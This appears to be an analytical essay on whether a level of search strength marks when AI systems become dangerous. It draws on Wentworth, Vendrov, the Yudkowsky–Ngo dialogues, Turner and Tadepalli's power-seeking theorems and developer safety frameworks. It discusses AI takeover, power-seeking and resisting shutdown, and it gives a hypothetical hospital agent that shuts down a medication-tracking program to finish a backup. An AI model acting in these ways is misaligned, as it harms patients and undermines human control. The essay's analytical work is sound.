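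Such a procedure needs heuristics that work for many goals, and Wentworth argues that it can produce them by ignoring some constraints. If you ignore the walls of a maze, the shortest path is a straight line, and its length is a useful guide when solving the maze with its walls. Someone with little free time can start by looking for a gap in the calendar, whether planning a meeting or a holiday. These heuristics depend much more on the environment than on the goal.

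He expects training to favour such a procedure because training tends to favour compact solutions, and one planner for all goals is more compact than a separate planner for each. Elsewhere, he mentioned that a network might suddenly acquire general search and so become much more capable. Its competence would then extend to goals that nobody trained it to pursue, so danger could plausibly begin at that point.

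In *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search*, Ivan Vendrov argued that training is unlikely to produce a network that searches internally. Programmers like short programs, and the shortest program for a task is often a search. Gradient descent instead favors the best approximate answer within a fixed amount of computation, and evaluating each candidate uses computation that could have improved the network's first guess. Vendrov made an exception for tasks with few regularities, such as randomly generated mazes. The search that researchers later found in a network trained to play Sokoban fits that exception fairly well.

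Part of the disagreement was about what "search" means. Vendrov calls a process more search-like the more candidates it evaluates, so a person who weighs a few dozen possibilities is hardly searching. Wentworth judges a process by the range of problems it can handle, and counts people as a central example of search.

This matters for the threshold because Wentworth's distinct capacity concerns how general a search is rather than how strong. A planner that looks only two steps ahead might accept any goal, while a chess engine that looks dozens of plies ahead accepts only one. If a network did suddenly acquire general search, it could become far more flexible without searching any deeper or more broadly. *Optimization*, a page by the Dovetail group, allows for this difference by listing retargetability (how easily one can point a system at a different goal) as a measure separate from bits.

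### Deep problem-solving, or a matter of degree

In conversations with the AI researcher Richard Ngo in September 2021, Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that abilities as different as proving theorems, doing science and taking over the world share a common structure. They all involve looking for inputs that lead, through a complicated reality, to high-scoring results. He compared this to driving, where nobody can build a system that is very good at driving red cars but lacks the basic ability to drive blue ones, even if it has never driven a blue one.

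On one view, a system is dangerous if its search is strong enough, and how it plans matters little. Yudkowsky suggested imagining a malfunctioning time machine that outputs whatever will in fact lead to the most paperclips. This machine would be dangerous even though it has no mind.

Several of his remarks imply a threshold. He thought an AI at the level of a "village idiot", trained only on subjects like mathematics, would probably not destroy the world, and he was more worried about one at Einstein's level. He also expected less than five years between roughly human-level AI and systems that would destroy the world if someone "cranked them up", meaning ran them for longer on more processors. He pointed out that one could run MuZero at a greater search depth but not GPT-3, and he expected the dangerous system to have such a setting. Language models have since gained a similar setting, which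 lets users control how long they reason. The four-in-a-row experiments suggest that raising it doesn't always make the models search deeper in a way that affects their choices.

Ngo answered that modelling the real world and reasoning about how to affect it both come in degrees. A system might model anything from physics equations, which are barely distinguishable from mathematics, to people moving around in physical bodies. How much it reasons about affecting the world might depend on its training data. He imagined an AI that is excellent at running experiments for a few hours or days but loses track of what it's doing after a week, because nobody trained it to work for that long. There might be a wide gap between an AI that could help with alignment research and one that would decide to seize power.

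Yudkowsky replied that the amount matters less than the facilities behind it. In his example, making one mRNA vaccine in the sixteenth century would have been about as hard as making millions. This is a good point about abilities that need a lot of machinery before they work at all, but it doesn't establish where the machinery for dangerous planning is complete, or whether that machinery has one main component or many that arrive separately. One reader of the dialogues said the underlying model put AI capabilities on a single line of increasingly deep problem-solving, with world takeover at the far end, and couldn't see what justified it. Searches are only partially ordered, which gives this doubt some support.

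Yudkowsky's position didn't require a fixed level of search strength. He thought it possible, though not certain, that a shallow system could prove the abc conjecture, a famous problem in number theory, by memorizing a huge number of patterns and searching very deeply. His model of intelligence didn't rule out a superhuman theorem-prover of this kind that had no wider aims. He saw no way to use one to save the world, but he allowed that a very deep search could be relatively safe if it stayed within mathematics.

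### Weak decision rules

Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, prove results that complicate the expectation that AI systems with weaker ways of choosing should seek power less. That expectation assumes that strong search is what makes AI systems seek power.

Turner and Tadepalli's simplest example is a game of Pac-Man with three possible endings. A ghost kills Pac-Man immediately, or he survives and reaches either a cherry or an apple. A utility function assigns the values 10, 5 and 0 to these endings in some order. Two of the six possible orders make the ghost the best ending and four make one of the fruits the best, so most of these utility functions favour staying alive. They call staying alive power-seeking in a broad sense, because it keeps more options open.

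The general result concerns two sets of outcomes, A and B. A decision rule is retargetable from A to B if some way of reshuffling its goal turns every version that favours A into one that favours B. If there are n such reshuffles, and they never produce the same version twice, then at least n times as many of the reshuffled versions of any goal favour B as favour A. In the Pac-Man example, n is 2.

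They show that this holds for agents that maximize utility, agents that minimize it, satisficers (which choose at random among outcomes that are good enough), quantilizers and best-of-n. The next table shows how often Pac-Man survives, calculated using their definition of best-of-n.

| Candidates drawn | Ghost has the highest value | Ghost has the middle value | Ghost has the lowest value | Average |
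|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 67% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 44% | 67% | 89% | 67% |
| 10 | 2% | 98% | 100% | 67% |

Pac-Man survives two times out of three even without search, when only one candidate is drawn, because he survives in two of the three endings. Drawing more candidates makes the ending depend more on the goal, but the survival rate averaged over all goals stays the same. In this example, search strength adds nothing to the tendency to survive, which comes entirely from the number of endings in which he survives.

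The guarantee can also be weak. A satisficer that accepts any ending worth at least 3 is equally likely to choose the ghost or a fruit under four of the six orders, and always chooses a fruit under the other two. This satisfies the theorem because the satisficer is never more likely to choose the ghost than a fruit.

The proofs depend on assumptions that may not hold for real systems. They count goals without accounting for which ones training is likely to produce. The best-of-n and quantilizer procedures in the proofs also draw candidates uniformly from all outcomes, whereas a network's proposals are far from uniform. If a network almost never proposes resisting shutdown, the symmetry that the proof relies on no longer holds.

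A rule also has to choose among outcomes, not just immediate actions. Turner and Tadepalli illustrate this with the video game Montezuma's Revenge, where the player has five possible first actions. Suppose all of them except climbing down a ladder lead to death. A rule that picks the action with the highest immediate reward chooses one of the other four under most reward functions, so the player tends to die. Looking ahead does matter here, because under a rule that chooses by where the player ends up, the player tends to climb down and live.

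Competence also matters. DQN, a learning algorithm from 2015, never gets out of the game's first room, so no choice of rewards can send it elsewhere. Turner and Tadepalli expect better algorithms to be easier to retarget because they can reach more outcomes. They thought the agents of 2022 were safe because those agents couldn't learn such complicated sequences of actions, not because they lacked a reason to avoid being switched off. So the results leave room for a threshold in what an agent can bring about, which an agent can pass through stored skills as well as through search.

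### What a search is aimed at

Two equally strong searches can differ in whether their results are meant to change the world. In *Thoughts on Dangerous Learned Optimization*, Peter Barnett distinguishes search that a system runs as part of a task from optimization for a goal in the world. Finding the biggest rock in a list of sizes is the first kind, while trying to acquire the biggest rock is the second. He sees no strong argument that the list search is dangerous, and he expects networks trained only to predict text to develop searches like it. He says he is confused about the subject and isn't sure the distinction is real.

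A commenter, drawing on Yudkowsky's arguments, asked Barnett to imagine that the supposedly harmless optimization could solve really hard problems. Barnett replied that such a model would answer an unfamiliar question well or badly, and he saw no reason for it to start changing the world. But he made an exception for a model trained by reward over a long conversation, because its outputs affect what it sees next and it would already be optimizing the state of something outside itself. Developers now train many language models by reward and let them act on computers, so his safe category covers fewer important systems than it did when he wrote.

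Yudkowsky had raised a related difficulty in a discussion with Ngo. A planner that only solves hypothetical problems might be somewhat safer, but if someone gives it the actual world as its hypothetical, it becomes the dangerous planner with no internal change. Barnett's distinction is therefore partly about how people use a system, and it can disappear when they connect a search's output to something that acts.

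Dovetail hypothesizes that people could build very powerful optimizers safely by confining them to a domain. It compares this to electricity, which could do great damage outside the wires but stays inside them, and engineers understand the physics well enough to rely on that. Nobody has a comparable theory for trained networks. Dovetail also points out that some systems may be confined only for a time, like a ball resting in a shallow dip, and that such temporary stability is poorly understood. The hypothesis is a good reason to reject, in principle, the claim that a fixed level of search strength marks danger, but it doesn't yet give developers a way to check that a particular system will stay confined.

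Many arguments about AI risk assume that human values are fragile, meaning that if a powerful system optimizes for slightly different values, the result will be nearly worthless to people. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith asks whether such an outcome requires extreme optimization.

Even a mild effort to make paperclips produces very little that people value, so no threshold of search strength marks the danger in that case. But paperclips are far from human values. An AI that is helpful, harmless and honest would probably behave much like one with slightly distorted ideas of those qualities if both optimized only mildly. Carlsmith thinks optimization must be somewhat extreme before values this close together lead to different results, but he leaves open how extreme.

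A wider range of options can make similar values disagree, just as more extreme options can. One of his examples of similar values is the pair of theories that aim for the highest total welfare and the highest average welfare. If the number of people is fixed, the two always rank outcomes in the same order, however strong the search. If the population can vary, they can disagree even when there are only two options. Between 10 people with a welfare of 8 each and 20 people with a welfare of 5 each, the total favours the larger group, by 100 to 80, and the average favours the smaller one, by 8 to 5. As with the over-optimization peaks in reward models, the point at which a slightly wrong objective does harm depends on where it is wrong and on whether the search can reach those options.

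### Two test cases

A chess engine that examines 100 million positions before each move does about 27 bits of search by the log₂ n count, and it can only output moves.

An agent with administrator access to a hospital's computers has to finish a backup overnight. A language model writes four plans, and the agent quickly estimates each plan's chance of finishing on time, then carries out the one with the highest estimate. Three plans are sensible. The fourth gets the highest estimate, but it shuts down every other program that uses the disks, including the one that tracks patients' medication. The agent has compared four options one step deep, which is 2 bits of search.

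| Rule for calling a system dangerous | Chess engine | Hospital agent |
|---|---|---|
| It runs any internal search | Dangerous | Dangerous |
| Its search exceeds 1 bit | Dangerous | Dangerous |
| Its search exceeds 10 bits | Dangerous | Safe |
| Its search exceeds 30 bits | Safe | Safe |
| Its search is strong enough to cause serious harm with its own access and safeguards | Safe | Dangerous |

Only the last rule classifies both cases correctly. Choosing different numbers wouldn't fix the others, because the engine has the stronger search but does less harm, so any fixed threshold that catches the agent also catches the engine. Measuring search in a better unit than bits wouldn't help either if the engine still scored higher.

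The relative claim fits the cases partly because it is vague, but it points to things people can check, such as which systems the agent can reach and whether anyone reviews its plan before it acts. If the agent could only read the disks, the same choice would do no damage.

The engine is safe partly because its output is narrow and partly because it models only the board, so its search can't select a move for its effect on the person playing it. Yudkowsky points out that every output of an AI has effects in the world, and even a game of 40 moves, with 30 options each, could in principle transmit almost 200 bits of information to the person watching. A program with the same search and output, but with a detailed model of its opponent's psychology, would be harder to call safe.

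### How good proposals replace depth

The hospital agent's weak search didn't make its plans weak. The language model supplied plans of perhaps a dozen steps, already in an order that works, so the agent didn't have to look that far ahead.

Suppose that only one in a trillion random sequences of commands would finish the backup. Finding one among random sequences takes about 40 bits of selection. If one in four of the model's proposals works, training has supplied 38 of those bits and the search needs to supply only 2. With four proposals and an accurate score, the agent finds a working plan 68% of the time. A search among random sequences would need about a trillion candidates to do as well. Hubinger and colleagues' hypothesis about a minimum number of bits allows for this, since training can supply most of the bits.

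The researcher Rohin Shah made a similar argument to Wentworth. A network can't choose the best of 10¹⁰⁰ plans with the computation available to it. It might consider ten plans, or a million, but most of the optimization would happen in generating those plans. Vendrov draws the same conclusion about a network that takes five steps of gradient descent before it acts. The search contributes only a small part of the optimization, and the process that chose the starting point contributes the rest.

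Yudkowsky described to Ngo how a cat learns to catch mice. He said that failed attempts adjust many small parts of the cat's brain, so that its stored responses later all work towards catching mice, though none of them needs to involve search at the time. He added that people do more explicit searching than cats, which is partly why people have spaceships.

Barnett expects a system that optimizes to keep doing so in unfamiliar situations, possibly with catastrophic results, whereas one that doesn't optimize may just stop working. Vendrov similarly suspects that, among equally capable systems, those that search are more likely to go badly wrong outside their training. He is less sure about networks such as AlphaZero's when they run without tree search, because they learned to imitate the results of a search and might fail in the same ways. Measuring search strength could therefore help predict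 how a system behaves under new conditions, though it can't show how much harm the system could do under familiar ones.

### How developers draw the line

AI companies define their own thresholds by what a model can accomplish. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) sets two levels of cyberattack capability. A model reaches High if it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling up attacks, such as by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. It reaches Critical if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help.

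According to the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card*, OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High in February 2026 as a precaution. *Path to Astra* (September 2026) names GPT-6 Astra as OpenAI's first model at the Critical level. Neither level requires the model to search, so a model that recognized every flaw instantly would qualify. Searching through billions of programs would not qualify a model that found no flaws.

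Other companies' thresholds differ in which harms they cover and whether people take part in causing them. In *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* (June 2026), Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers but hadn't crossed the company's threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. That threshold concerns what people could do with a model's help, while OpenAI's Critical level includes attacks by the model itself.

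Google DeepMind comes closest to a threshold for internal reasoning. Its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) has levels for instrumental reasoning, which is reasoning about what would help to achieve a goal. The first level also depends on what the reasoning makes possible. A model reaches it when its reasoning makes it aware enough of its situation, and stealthy enough, that the company can't rule out the model seriously undermining human control.

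This approach fits the two test cases well, because it counts search and stored skill together and doesn't require anyone to find a search inside a network. Its weakness is that results depend on how much search the testers use. A model that fails a task in ten attempts may succeed in a thousand, so a developer who tests with little search can place a model below a threshold that it will cross when users search more. The test description should therefore include search strength, even if the threshold doesn't.

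### Why a time horizon isn't planning depth

METR's 50% time horizon is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. It is not a search depth, though the name may suggest one. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put Claude Opus 4.5 at 320 minutes, before a correction that lowered recent figures by up to 20%. By May, METR had recorded at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, but it considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

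These times measure how long people took to do the tasks, so they don't show that a model plans five or sixteen hours ahead. A model may finish much faster, and neither it nor the person has to foresee the end of the task at the start. A programmer with a five-hour job writes some code, runs it, reads the error message and fixes the problem. Each step may need only a little foresight because the programmer can already see the results of the last one. Ngo gave the example of writing a poem, where he might plan only a few words ahead and still produce a highly polished whole.

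Greater reliability alone can lengthen a model's time horizon. Suppose a task consists of 320 one-minute steps and any mistake ruins it. To complete the task half the time, a model has to get each step right about 99.78% of the time. If the model halves its error rate, from 0.22% to 0.11%, its horizon doubles to about 640 minutes, even though it looks no further ahead. Real tasks allow some recovery from mistakes, so the numbers would differ, but greater reliability could still lengthen the horizon.

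A system can also plan deeply without having a useful time horizon. A chess engine searches dozens of plies ahead but would fail all of METR's software tasks. Time horizons are evidence about how much a model can get done, so they are closer to the developers' thresholds than to a measure of search.

### What a search-based threshold would have to specify

A search-strength threshold could still be useful, especially for deciding how much computing time to allow a model, but only alongside a good deal of other information.

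- The harm, and how likely it has to be before the system counts as dangerous.
- The domain, including the tools the system can use and what its model of the world covers. The chess engine differs from the hospital agent in both.
- The source of the proposals, and how often they include a harmful plan without any search.
- The score that the search maximizes, and where it departs from what people want.
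- The effective depth of the search, which may differ from the depth shown in a reasoning trace.
- The opposition, and whether anyone can interrupt the plan between steps.

Jones's simple game, in which the highest random number wins, illustrates how much the opposition matters. An attacker who draws 1,000 numbers wins 10% of the time if the defenders draw 9,000, but 91% of the time if they draw only 100.

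Once these things are fixed, a developer can calculate a threshold. Suppose a small share of a model's proposals would cause serious harm, the score always ranks those proposals first, and the developer will accept a 10% chance of choosing one. If the share is 1%, the risk passes 10% when the search compares 11 candidates. At 0.1% it takes 106 candidates, and at 0.01% it takes 1,054. The threshold rises about a hundredfold across these cases because the share of harmful proposals falls, while the search method stays the same.
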